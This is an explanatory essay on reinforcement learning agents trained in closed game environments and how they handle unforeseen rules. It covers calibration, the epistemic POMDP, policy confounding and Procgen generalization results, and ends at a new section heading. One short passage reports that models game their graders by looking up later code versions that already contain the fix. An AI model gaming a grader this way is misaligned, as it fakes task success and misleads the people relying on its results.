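# What agents trained in closed game environments learn about open-ended uncertainty

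## Closed games, open worlds and the kinds of uncertainty

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing a sequence of actions, such as moving pieces on a board, steering a character or running commands on a computer. Many agents get their skill from reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. This training nearly always takes place in a purpose-built setting, such as a board game, a simulator, a copy of a website or a set of programming exercises, where the designer decides in advance what can happen and what counts as success. Outside such settings nobody has decided these things, and researchers disagree about how well the habits an agent forms in training carry over. The worry is that agents will fail when something happens that no designer listed, and that they will be fully confident when they do.

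### How an agent learns from a game

*Frozen Lake*, a teaching example from the widely used software library Gymnasium, shows the whole procedure on a small scale. The agent starts in one corner of a four-by-four grid of ice and tries to reach the opposite corner without falling into a hole. It can move left, right, up or down, but the ice is slippery. In the code of gmgn, a port of the game, the agent moves in its chosen direction one time in three and slides to one side or the other the rest of the time. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole, and the agent then starts again.

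The vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. The agent is what learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. The agent's square is the state, its move is the action, and the point at the end is the reward. The policy is the rule that picks a move for each square; in larger games it is usually a neural network. At each step the agent observes the state, the policy picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make moves that tended to lead to reward more likely.

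An agent can learn subtle behavior over thousands of runs. Suppose it stands at the left edge of the board, with a hole to its right, and needs to go down. If it chooses "down", it has a one-in-three chance of sliding into the hole. If it chooses "left", into the edge of the board, it can only stay put, slide up or slide down. A well-trained agent therefore pushes against the edge and waits to slide down. Nobody programmed this caution, but it applies only to one hazard that the designer put there, with fixed odds.

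Language models go through the same loop, with larger states and actions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) treats the state as the whole history of the interaction so far, and an action as a stretch of text, such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry in a collaboration with the research group Epoch AI, give examples of the training settings. In one, the model is given a software project with a bug and must get the failing tests to pass. In another, it must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a clone of Airbnb. A grader, usually a program, scores each attempt, and the training process uses the scores to update the model's weights.

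A common training method compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, a success scores 1 and a failure 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The update then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training on tasks where a program can mark the answers right or wrong is called RL with verifiable rewards. *RLVE* (2025) builds its environments from a question template, a generator that fills it with new problems, and a verifier. In a sorting task, the generator produces arrays of numbers for the model to put in ascending order.

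### What makes an environment closed

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calls games closed worlds because they have a finite (if very large) number of states, a finite number of actions, and well-defined rules for what each action does. For training, it also matters that the score is fixed, that the agent's experience centers on it, and that failure has little consequence because the environment resets. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), for example, a model that uses up its 100 turns without submitting an answer scores zero, and the next episode begins.

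Usually a solution also exists, and builders of training environments go to some trouble to make sure of it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a model trained to operate desktop software, states the condition as a pair of equations. With R for the verifier, E₀ for the starting state and E* for a finished state that the task generator can reach,

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

The task must begin unsolved, and there must be a reachable state that the verifier accepts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2 or 3% of attempts, since a task that nobody ever solves may be impossible. Tasks can also be too easy to be useful. In the environment in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model diagnoses computing jobs that are all broken, and the grader already has each diagnosis. The environment's designers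 aimed for a mid-tier model to score between 0.60 and 0.75.

*UI-Mate*'s pipeline also screens its demonstration data for ambiguous or infeasible tasks and discards practice runs in which the environment malfunctioned. This is sound engineering, because a model trained with a faulty grader learns the wrong lessons. But it also removes many unplanned problems before the model can learn from them.

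A closed environment can be very large. Go is closed even though it has more positions than anyone could list, while an ordinary kitchen is open. Environments designed to be closed can also allow things their designers did not anticipate. Barber and Denain report that models find ways to game their graders, for instance by looking up later versions of a software project that already contain the fix.

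Open-ended uncertainty, which means not knowing the full list of things that might happen, is different from open-endedness as defined in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). There, a system is open-ended if its output keeps surprising an observer who can still learn from it. By that definition the Go program AlphaGo is open-ended, since it kept finding strategies new to human experts, all within the fixed rules of Go.

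### Dice, unseen levels and house rules

A backgammon player cannot predict the next roll but knows that a double six comes up, on average, once in 36 throws. Practice does not make the roll more predictable. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin for dice.

A player starting an unseen level of a video game faces a different kind of uncertainty. The pits and enemies have definite places, which the player will learn in a few attempts. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data removes.

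Suppose a guest plays Monopoly in a house where landing on Free Parking wins all the fines paid so far, and nobody mentions this rule. The rule is missing from the guest's list of things that could happen, which is different from being on the list and judged unlikely. Another hundred games by the printed rules would not add it, and would only make the guest surer of the printed rules. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, give the example of a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts moving like a bishop or a king. They call this Knightian uncertainty and argue that research on game-playing agents has mostly left it out. In their definition, the rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly at any point, and the player does not know which games are possible.

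Which of these cases applies depends on the player's experience. For a guest who has played Monopoly in fifty houses, an unfamiliar house rule is more like an unseen level.

The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, whose own distinction was slightly different. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated odds that one can calculate, as with a die, from odds that one can count up from past cases, as a fire insurer does, and both of these from mere estimates. Knight's example of an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a situation so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight used "risk" for measurable odds and "uncertainty" for the rest. The manufacturer can probably list the possible outcomes well enough, but doesn't know their odds. Knight mentions only in passing events so unexpected by anyone that they hardly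 count as errors of judgment. The AI literature uses "Knightian" in a sense closer to these unexpected events than to the factory example.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, asked what a problem must look like before anyone can calculate an answer. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg has two possible states, and each act has a known consequence in each state. For example, breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five, while breaking it into the saucer only adds some washing-up.

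With some made-up values, the choice becomes arithmetic. Suppose each egg in the omelet is worth 1 point, washing the saucer subtracts half a point, and the sixth egg has probability p of being rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is then worth 6(1 − p) points on average, breaking it into the saucer 5.5 − p, and throwing it away 5. The cautious option, the saucer, is best when p is between 10% and 50%, so deciding whether to use it requires a value for p.

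If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, Savage's solution is to add states that specify both whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. This works for any question the cook thinks to ask, but not for those that never occur to the cook, and Savage did not claim that people could think of everything. Savage called planning one's whole life this way "utterly ridiculous" and considered even a picnic or a game of chess too complex for it. The theory is meant for what Savage called small worlds, simplified problems in which a person really can consider the possibilities before acting.

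In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that later economists dropped this restriction and treated the theory as the rational way to decide everything. He also remarks that a game is a small world almost by definition. He and Savage have different obstacles in mind, which is why this remark seems to conflict with Savage's comment about chess. The difficulty in chess is its size, which a fast enough computer would overcome, but more computing power would not help the guest at the Monopoly table.

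Nassim Taleb, a former trader, coined the term "ludic fallacy", from the Latin for games, for the mistake of applying game-like thinking to life. His draft chapter *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd* describes a Las Vegas casino that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and on surveillance against cheats. Its worst losses and near misses came from outside gambling. A tiger maimed the star of its main show, which cost around $100 million. An employee hid tax forms under a desk for years, and the casino nearly lost its license as a result. Taleb estimates that such events outweighed the gambling risks by nearly 1,000 to 1, but this is a rough calculation for one casino, so the ratio deserves little weight.

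In a footnote to the same chapter, Taleb reports a suggestion from his colleague Mark Spitznagel that competitive fighting trains athletes to ignore whatever the rules forbid, such as a surprise knife, so that champions might be the most vulnerable people in a street fight. If that is right, training in a closed game teaches people not to look for what lies outside its rules, as well as leaving them ignorant of it. Taleb offers no data, and experiments would be needed to show whether anything similar happens to artificial agents.

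### Brittleness, overconfidence and caution

Riedl gives the example of a key that has opened a door thousands of times, until somebody changes the lock. A household robot that keeps turning the old key and never gets in is brittle, because its performance has collapsed after a small change in its surroundings. The failure alone doesn't show how confident the robot was. It is also overconfident if it puts its chance of getting in at 95%. If it puts the chance at 5% but keeps turning until the key snaps, its estimate is reasonable but it lacks caution, meaning the disposition to stop, ask, test or take a reversible step when the situation may lie outside what it learned.

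These problems need different remedies. More varied practice might make a robot less brittle without making it less overconfident. A better estimate of its chances of success would not help a robot that ignores its estimates. And a robot that calls its owner at every door is too cautious to be much use.

Knight saw the same separation in people. Their confidence in their judgments is largely independent of how good those judgments are, and their willingness to take chances is distinct from both. Many people act on assumptions they themselves consider doubtful.

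Researchers can measure an agent's confidence in three ways, which may give different results. The simplest is to ask the agent how confident it is. A language model can give a percentage along with its answer, but that percentage is also text that training has shaped.

Another is to look at how sharply the policy prefers one action. Many policies assign a probability to every available move, and entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are: −Σ p log₂ p. Four equally likely moves give 2 bits, while a policy that puts 97% on one move and 1% on each of the other three gives about 0.24 bits. A sharp policy shows that one action did better than the others in training, not that the action will work. The agent on the frozen lake may choose "left" practically every time because it is the best move available, and still end up in the water on some runs.

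The last way is to watch what the agent does when acting risks a loss. Savage insisted on inferring preferences from choices rather than from answers to introspective questions, and Binmore describes a parallel tradition that infers beliefs from bets. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 9, and stopping scores 0. Going ahead is then worth it only if the chance of success is above 90%, so an agent that goes ahead is acting as if it were at least that sure. But it may just like gambling, and we can't tell which from its behavior alone. If failing is no worse than stopping, we learn almost nothing about the agent's confidence when it goes ahead.

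Once any measure gives a probability of success, the next step is to compare that probability with the agent's results. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. If an agent states 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds at six, its confidence exceeds its success rate by 30 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed at six or fewer of ten tasks only about 1.3% of the time.

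Expected calibration error extends this to a mixture of confidence levels. The evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks:

ECE = Σ (tasks in bin ÷ all tasks) × |success rate − average confidence|

With only the ten tasks above, the error is 0.3. Adding ten tasks on which the agent states 60% confidence and succeeds at six lowers the error to 0.15, because stated confidence matches the success rate on half the tasks. The measure ignores whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident, so an agent that states 30% and succeeds 60% of the time also scores 0.3. An agent that states 60% for every task and succeeds 60% of the time scores zero, even though its estimates give no indication of which tasks it will fail.

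Knight wrote a century ago that we can only find out how reliable someone's estimates are by comparing many of them with what happened, which turns an estimate into a statistic. This requires a group of similar cases. A benchmark provides such a group, so a good calibration score is evidence about tasks like those in the benchmark. It is much less clear which cases to group with the changed lock or the unmentioned house rule.

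## Theory: what reward in a closed environment teaches about the unknown

An agent in a closed environment learns whatever brings it the most reward, on average, across the situations its designer supplied. Some theorists attribute its later difficulties to ordinary ignorance. After practicing on a limited number of levels, the agent doesn't know enough about the next one, and its training never taught it to account for what it doesn't know. Others argue more broadly that the mathematics of RL has no place for outcomes nobody listed, so no amount of RL training can prepare an agent for them.

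### Hidden information on a fully visible screen

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that has to feed the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map, which always marks the otters correctly. The robot trained in a fixed set of zoos and learned to read their maps perfectly, so using the map was always better than peeking. With an unfamiliar map, the robot might be right only 80% of the time, for example. Peeking would then be the better choice, even though it was never the best choice in any zoo where the robot trained.

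RL usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. Every such process has a best policy that depends only on the current state and always picks the same action in it. If something relevant is hidden, like an opponent's cards in poker, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and the best policy usually needs memory.

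Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training hides information even when the agent can see the whole screen. The map shows where the otters are, but a robot that isn't sure how to read it doesn't know where they are. They call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP. After training on data D, many environments M remain consistent with everything the agent has seen, each with some probability P(M | D). A test episode works as if someone drew one of these environments at random and didn't tell the agent which. The expected test score of a policy π is

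J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is the policy's score in environment M. The best policy for unseen levels maximizes this average, and it can differ a good deal from the best policy for the training levels.

The equation holds only if the probabilities match how environments really arise. An environment that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees, so the epistemic POMDP covers unseen levels of a video game but not a house rule that nobody thought of.

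### Guessing until right

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and names the garment. If it guesses wrong, it loses one point and sees the same picture again. The episode ends after a right guess or after 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Given a new picture, the agent either named the garment correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label on every turn. Two altered versions of the agent had the same training score but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other ruled out each label that had failed.

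Suppose the probabilities for a new picture are 0.4 for "shirt", 0.3 for "coat" and 0.3 for "dress".

| Strategy | Chance of ever being right | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 40% | 1 if right, otherwise endless |
| Pick all three equally often | 100% | 3.00 |
| Best random strategy without memory | 100% | 2.99 |
| Elimination, starting with "shirt" | 100% | 1.90 |

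Elimination takes 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 guesses on average. Under a random strategy, the agent names label i with probability qᵢ on every turn, whatever it has already tried. If label i is right, the agent needs 1/qᵢ guesses on average, so the average over all labels, weighted by their probabilities pᵢ, is Σ pᵢ/qᵢ. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best qᵢ are proportional to the square roots of the pᵢ. Here the agent should say "shirt" about 36.6% of the time and each of the others 31.7%, for an average of (√0.4 + √0.3 + √0.3)², or 2.99 guesses. This is hardly better than picking evenly, which takes 3. Nearly all of the improvement comes from remembering what has already failed. With the limit of 20 guesses, always saying "shirt" loses 12 points on average and elimination loses 0.9.

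Training doesn't teach elimination because the agent eventually knows the label of every training picture. Its first guess is then always right, so an agent that would repeat a wrong guess forever gets the same reward as one that would eliminate. The agent does make mistakes early in training, but the same pictures keep coming back, and learning their labels removes the loss entirely, while elimination would only reduce it. In the standard setup the agent also gets no record of its earlier guesses, so after a wrong guess it sees the same picture again and a fixed policy gives the same answer.

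The agent doesn't have to be overconfident to do this. It could give "shirt" a 40% probability, be perfectly calibrated, and still say "shirt" twenty times, because it has no policy that uses the other 60%.

### Caution that is never the best move

Another of Ghosh and colleagues' examples concerns caution. An agent may pull lever 1, pull lever 2 or stay put. In environment A, lever 1 earns 1 point and lever 2 loses 2. In environment B, the levers are swapped. Staying put scores 0 in both. If the environments are equally likely, each lever averages (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 points per turn, so an agent that can't tell them apart and has no memory should stay put. Yet staying put is the wrong move in both environments, so an agent that learned the best action for each one separately would never learn to do it.

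The best choice is different for an agent with memory, which can pull a lever once, see what happens, and pull the right lever from then on. It loses half a point on average on the first turn and gains a full point on every later one, so experimenting is better than staying put if there are two or more turns. If the wrong lever does more damage than later gains can make up for, staying put is best again. Closed environments are poor places to learn the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes, because most of them reset after a failure, which makes almost any mistake recoverable.

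A policy can also be the best one in nearly every environment and still do badly on average. Suppose pulling a lever gives 1 point in 99% of the possible environments and takes away 200 in the rest. Always pulling it is the best policy in that 99%, but it loses about 1 point per turn on average across all of them. An agent that tossed a coin each turn to decide whether to pull would lose half as much.

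Ghosh and colleagues also prove that general-purpose randomness does not solve the problem, because the right amount depends on how unfamiliar the situation is. A good maze solver should go straight through mazes like those it knows and move randomly only in unfamiliar ones. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalizes each for deviating from the combination of all four. In tests on four procedurally generated video games, with 200 training levels in each, LEEP beat the standard algorithm PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth.

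If this account is right, agents should score lower on unseen levels than on training levels, even when the same generator made both. The gap should shrink as the number of training levels grows, because an agent that has trained on enough maps can interpret a new one. Agents should also adapt better when their training includes episodes in which their first attempt fails and they can remember the failure.

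### Backtracking in language models

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models that reason in text. They treat a sentence such as "let's reconsider" as a return to an earlier step. When a model already knows the training answers, making a mistake and backtracking only adds text. They prove that a policy that never backtracks is optimal under the standard objective, and such a policy may just have memorized the answers.

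Their example of this loss is a branching tree with four equally likely answers. A policy that can't react to what it finds reaches the right answer a quarter of the time, while one that rules out each failed answer always reaches it. In deeper trees, the fixed policy's chance falls to 1 in 2^(d−1), where d is the depth. *ECHO* (2026) proves the same limit for language agents that gather evidence from an environment over several turns. At a depth of 6, a policy that ignores this evidence has at most a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding, while one that uses it can always succeed.

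These are existence proofs, with examples built to make the difference as large as possible. The tree also gives the agent a reliable signal each time it reaches a wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no such reward after training. The proof about backtracking shows only what training permits. Models trained by ordinary RL do often go back and correct themselves, and the theory only partly explains this.

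Zhang and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a model earned a reward only for repeating a symbol from its prompt exactly three times, then tested it with different symbols. A model trained with standard RL memorized the training solutions and failed. Their alternative method, which keeps several candidate answers and drops those that don't fit the feedback, taught the model to switch answers. On mathematics problems, it beat the usual method of comparing several attempts and used up to 50% less text.

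### Cues that hold only on the usual path

An agent can also be ignorant of the only environment it has ever been in, if it always takes the same route. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a T-shaped maze in which a green or purple signal, shown only once at the start, tells the agent which of two goals to head for. A well-trained agent goes up straight away on green and down on purple, and follows a separate path to each goal. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

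The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the right goal. Early in training, their scores rose in both the ordinary and icy mazes. Their scores in the icy maze fell only later, once the agents had settled into their routes.

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The agent's own behavior creates a correlation between its location and the signal. As long as it sticks to its routine, arriving at the green goal always earns +1. If it arrives another way, it earns +1 or −1 depending on the signal. The network has stopped using the signal, which is the only information that could have exposed the mistake. An estimate based on location alone would still be +1, so in this case the theory predicts overconfidence as well as failure.

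In another of their environments, the agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. Because it always starts near the key, it learns to treat being close to the door as a sign that it has the key. When the researchers started it close to the door, it headed for the door without the key. The effect can also occur without memory. In a third environment, the agent can see both its row and its column, but it learns to ignore the row because its usual route never leaves the top one.

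More varied experience helps but isn't always enough. DQN learns from a store of past attempts, including aimless ones from early in training, and it handled all three environments when the store was large. Its score in the icy maze fell when the store held only the latest 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones protected it in the T-shaped maze, but random actions were not enough in the key-and-door corridor. These environments are tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic environments.

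The choice of algorithm also affects what an agent learns. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, describes an office robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked one day, the robot goes through the printer room to get the coffee and comes back with a photocopy as well. As a remedy, Suau proposes the advantage function, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average for situations that look the same to the agent. A habit that accounts for most of the agent's experience is close to that average, so it gets little further reinforcement. In Suau's formula, a combination of state and action that makes up 95% of such cases is weighted 0.05, and one that makes up 5% is weighted 0.95.

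In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped when they were pushed off their routes, while agents trained on raw values didn't. Using advantages can't fully solve the problem, since PPO normally uses them and still failed in the icy maze. Suau finds that details such as the number of samples per update make a large difference.

An agent with policy confounding should look competent until something moves it off its usual path, and then fail in an ordinary part of its own environment. It can fail this way even if every event is one the environment already allows.

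### Outcomes missing from the mathematics

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, think the problem is more fundamental. They want agents that succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen, and they argue that RL's standard assumptions exclude such situations. The theory assumes that the world after training is the same as the world in training and will stay the same. It also treats each episode as independent of the next. A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly sooner is not penalized, because the next episode begins with new ones.

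RL also usually gives less weight to distant consequences, multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much as one happening now. The theory usually evaluates one agent at a time, but a company may put the same policy into hundreds of cars, which could all fail in the same rare weather on the same day.

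Some studies have relaxed each of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that the relaxed versions still require someone to specify in advance, in numbers, how the world might vary. Robust RL, for example, trains agents to withstand disturbances of a chosen kind and size, which helps more with a stronger wind than with a new kind of vehicle on the road.

They also claim that training can make matters worse. They give the example of an airplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination. Suppose carrying spare fuel lowers the score by 1 point per flight, and one flight in 200 has to divert, losing 1,000 points if it has no spare fuel. Carrying spare fuel then avoids an average loss of 5 points per flight, far more than the 1 point it takes away. In a simulator where no flight ever diverts, spare fuel only lowers the score, so a good enough optimizer will stop carrying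 it. A half-trained agent might still carry some by accident. If they are right, then beyond some point, longer training in a closed environment should make an agent more fragile against unlisted events, even while its score in the environment keeps rising.

They also don't expect a network's ability to generalize to solve the problem. In their illustration, an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness finds an unknown species whose measurements lie among the familiar ones. A network will infer whether it is edible from the known species with similar measurements, but a sensible forager leaves it alone because the species is new and a mistake would be fatal. After noticing that something is new, an agent also has to choose a suitable response, since doing nothing is safe with a mushroom but dangerous in the middle of a highway.

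Samothrakis and colleagues reach a similar view from research on games. They object that competitions in general game playing usually give the agent a model of the rules, which solves a large part of the problem in advance. They also fitted two standard learning methods to a simple pattern with a gap in the data. The average squared error was about 0.01 outside the gap, but inside it was 0.42 for one method and 0.29 for the other. They think a person would complete the pattern easily. They propose training agents on chess and testing them first on near variants, such as shuffled starting positions or new pieces, and then on backgammon or poker, with only five to ten demonstration games. On their account, agents that rely on statistical similarity should do much worse on backgammon or poker than on the chess variants.

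An animal has to gather food while keeping its risk of death within a survivable limit. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also argue that no single reward number, maximized on average, can represent a goal of this form, because extra food can't make up for exceeding the limit.

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, points out that the usual test on held-out data can't detect changes the developer failed to foresee and include. For example, a hospital that replaces its scanner may not discover that its diagnostic model handles the new images poorly until the diagnoses get worse.

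Lehman and colleagues are persuasive about what the standard theory assumes, but this doesn't show that agents trained under it must lack caution. They say there is no theoretical reason to expect a network to behave sensibly far from its training data, but there is also no theoretical reason to rule it out, and networks often do things that their training objective didn't require.

Their evidence that something better is possible is weaker, and it comes from biological evolution. They cite the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast water and thrived there. But species that arrived the same way and died get little attention. Evolution maintains many designs and discards the ones that fail, which makes life as a whole very robust but doesn't guarantee that any individual animal will survive. Someone with a single household robot needs that robot to cope.

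The claim is also too strong if "Knightian" has Knight's own meaning, in which the outcomes are known but the odds are not. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that handles this case. It chooses between two slot machines whose odds may change before every play, perhaps because an adversary changes them. The agent knows only that the first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. It picks the second because its worst case is better. It keeps doing so even if the first has been paying more, because an adversary could be using those payouts as bait. If there is no adversary, the agent may win much less than it could have. Someone also had to supply the list of machines, the possible payouts and the limits on the odds, so the agent does not account for unlisted outcomes.

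### Training on many tasks

The obvious reply is to train the agent in episodes that it starts without knowing the answer. Suppose the designer of the guessing game draws the right label afresh in every episode, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The agent can no longer memorize the answers. Elimination now saves more than one guess per episode compared with the best strategy without memory, so reward favors learning it if the agent can remember its guesses. This is an example of meta-learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns to adapt within each one.

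Lehman and colleagues answer that this still leaves the world closed, because the designer now lists tasks instead of situations. An ideal agent trained on a fixed collection of tasks learns to recognize which one it is facing and then carries out a solution it already knows, so it never needs to learn how to solve a new kind of task.

This answer is strongest for an agent with unlimited memory and a modest number of tasks. A real network has limited capacity, and with enough tasks, general methods of finding things out may be easier to learn than thousands of separate solutions. Those methods might extend to rules of an unfamiliar type, though nothing guarantees it.

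The two sides disagree about how far the benefits of varied training extend. If Lehman and colleagues are right, it should help only with the kinds of variation the designer included. A maze agent trained on many layouts would cope with a new layout but not with doors that start to lock. If the reply is right, agents with broader training should also do better with the locked doors, and should at least stop and investigate.

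### Knowledge from outside the game

A language model begins RL already knowing much more than a game can teach. Unlike the guest at the Monopoly table, a model that has read a good part of the internet has come across the Free Parking rule many times. It has also read about stuck locks, spare fuel and poisonous mushrooms. The model therefore already knows about many of the possibilities that are unlisted in its training environment.

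Lehman and colleagues accept that such models are useful in many open-world situations, that their training text contains discussions of Knightian uncertainty, and that the right prompt might make them more alert to it. They doubt that this is enough, since reasoning can serve someone who overlooks the unknown as easily as someone who takes it seriously. One of their examples of the models' weakness is ARC, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorization, but they add that it defeated language models only "until recently". ARC is therefore poor evidence for a permanent blind spot, because models stopped failing at it as they improved.

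During RL, a model that knows about house rules gains nothing from checking for them in an environment that has none, and each check uses up time and text. Reward could leave the habit of checking unchanged, or it could gradually remove the habit while leaving the knowledge intact. In the second case, the model would correctly describe the risk of missing a house rule when asked, but fail to check for one when acting.

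Comparing a model before and after RL on closed tasks would help decide this. If outside knowledge carries over into action, the trained model should still stop or ask when something seems wrong. If closed training weakens that habit, the trained model should stop or ask less often than the original, even when it still answers questions about the same risk correctly.

### Games of chance

Closed environments can teach some kinds of prudence, such as avoiding the holes in the frozen lake. A game version of Savage's omelet, with a visible clue to each egg's age, would teach an agent when to crack an egg into the saucer first. Good estimates earn more reward in such games, so we should expect an agent's choices to reflect the true odds closely. Many tasks used to train language models don't encourage even this kind of prudence, because pass-or-fail marking rewards guessing.

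The limitation is that the odds come from the game. Suppose an agent wins 95% of the time under the rules it knows, and would win 40% of the time if the rules had changed. If u is the chance that they have changed, its true chance of winning is

0.95 × (1 − u) + 0.40 × u

With u at 20%, this comes to 84%. But u was zero in every training game, so training gave the agent no reason to move from 95%. It would be perfectly calibrated in the game and 11 percentage points overconfident outside it. Lehman and colleagues suspect that training an agent to manage listed risks may increase its overconfidence about unlisted ones.

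If a designer changes the rules in one out of five training games, an agent that can't tell which games are affected will learn to act as though u were 20%. That is better than acting as though u were zero, but the 20% reflects only the designer's choice. Outside the training games, rules may change more or less often, and in other ways.

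## Experiments with unseen levels of generated games

In 2018, researchers still commonly tested a game-playing agent on its training levels. A high score could mean that the agent had learned the game or had only memorized a sequence of moves. Procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes the levels, helps distinguish the two because researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others from the same generator. The generalization gap is the agent's average score on the training levels minus its average score on the new ones. The theory of Ghosh and colleagues predicts that this gap shrinks as the number of training levels grows.

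### From one level to thousands

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a simple version of *Zelda*, in which the player has to grab a key and leave through a door while avoiding enemies. An agent trained on a single hand-made level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four hand-made levels, its average scores ranged from −0.58 to 0.07, and on three of them it did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. Training on four levels produced high scores on all four, but only 1.91 on the fifth.

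Training on a new generated level in every episode worked better, but it had limits. In *Frogs*, a version of the arcade game *Frogger*, agents that trained on gradually harder generated levels won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five hand-made levels. They had learned to play the levels that this generator makes, which is a narrower skill than playing *Frogs* in general. One of the hand-made levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the other four failures.

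How many levels does an agent need? Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to find out. The player starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right, and touching an obstacle on the way is fatal. They trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, all for the same number of steps. The better of their two network designs gave these results:

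| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 0.8 |

The gap shrinks as the theory predicts, but this takes thousands of levels even in a very simple game. In a maze game where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings, the gap was still more than 5 points after training on 32,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training. This raised scores on new levels more than any of four standard methods for preventing overfitting, perhaps because it pushed agents off their usual routes.

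CoinRun became the first of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in an easier mode, and is then tested on the full range of levels. Agents overfitted heavily to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels.

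In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave agents the same levels in the same order every time, as an ordinary video game does. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report results from a 2020 competition on a scale where 0 is roughly what an agent can score without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the maximum. With only 200 training levels per game, the winning team scored 0.61 and the organizers' baseline scored 0.20. With unlimited levels and the same number of training steps, they scored 0.77 and 0.37. The winners tripled the baseline's score on new levels when training levels were limited,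 but the limit lowered both scores by similar amounts (0.16 for the winners and 0.17 for the baseline). Their methods made agents learn faster but did little to solve the problem of having too few training levels.

### The coin that moved

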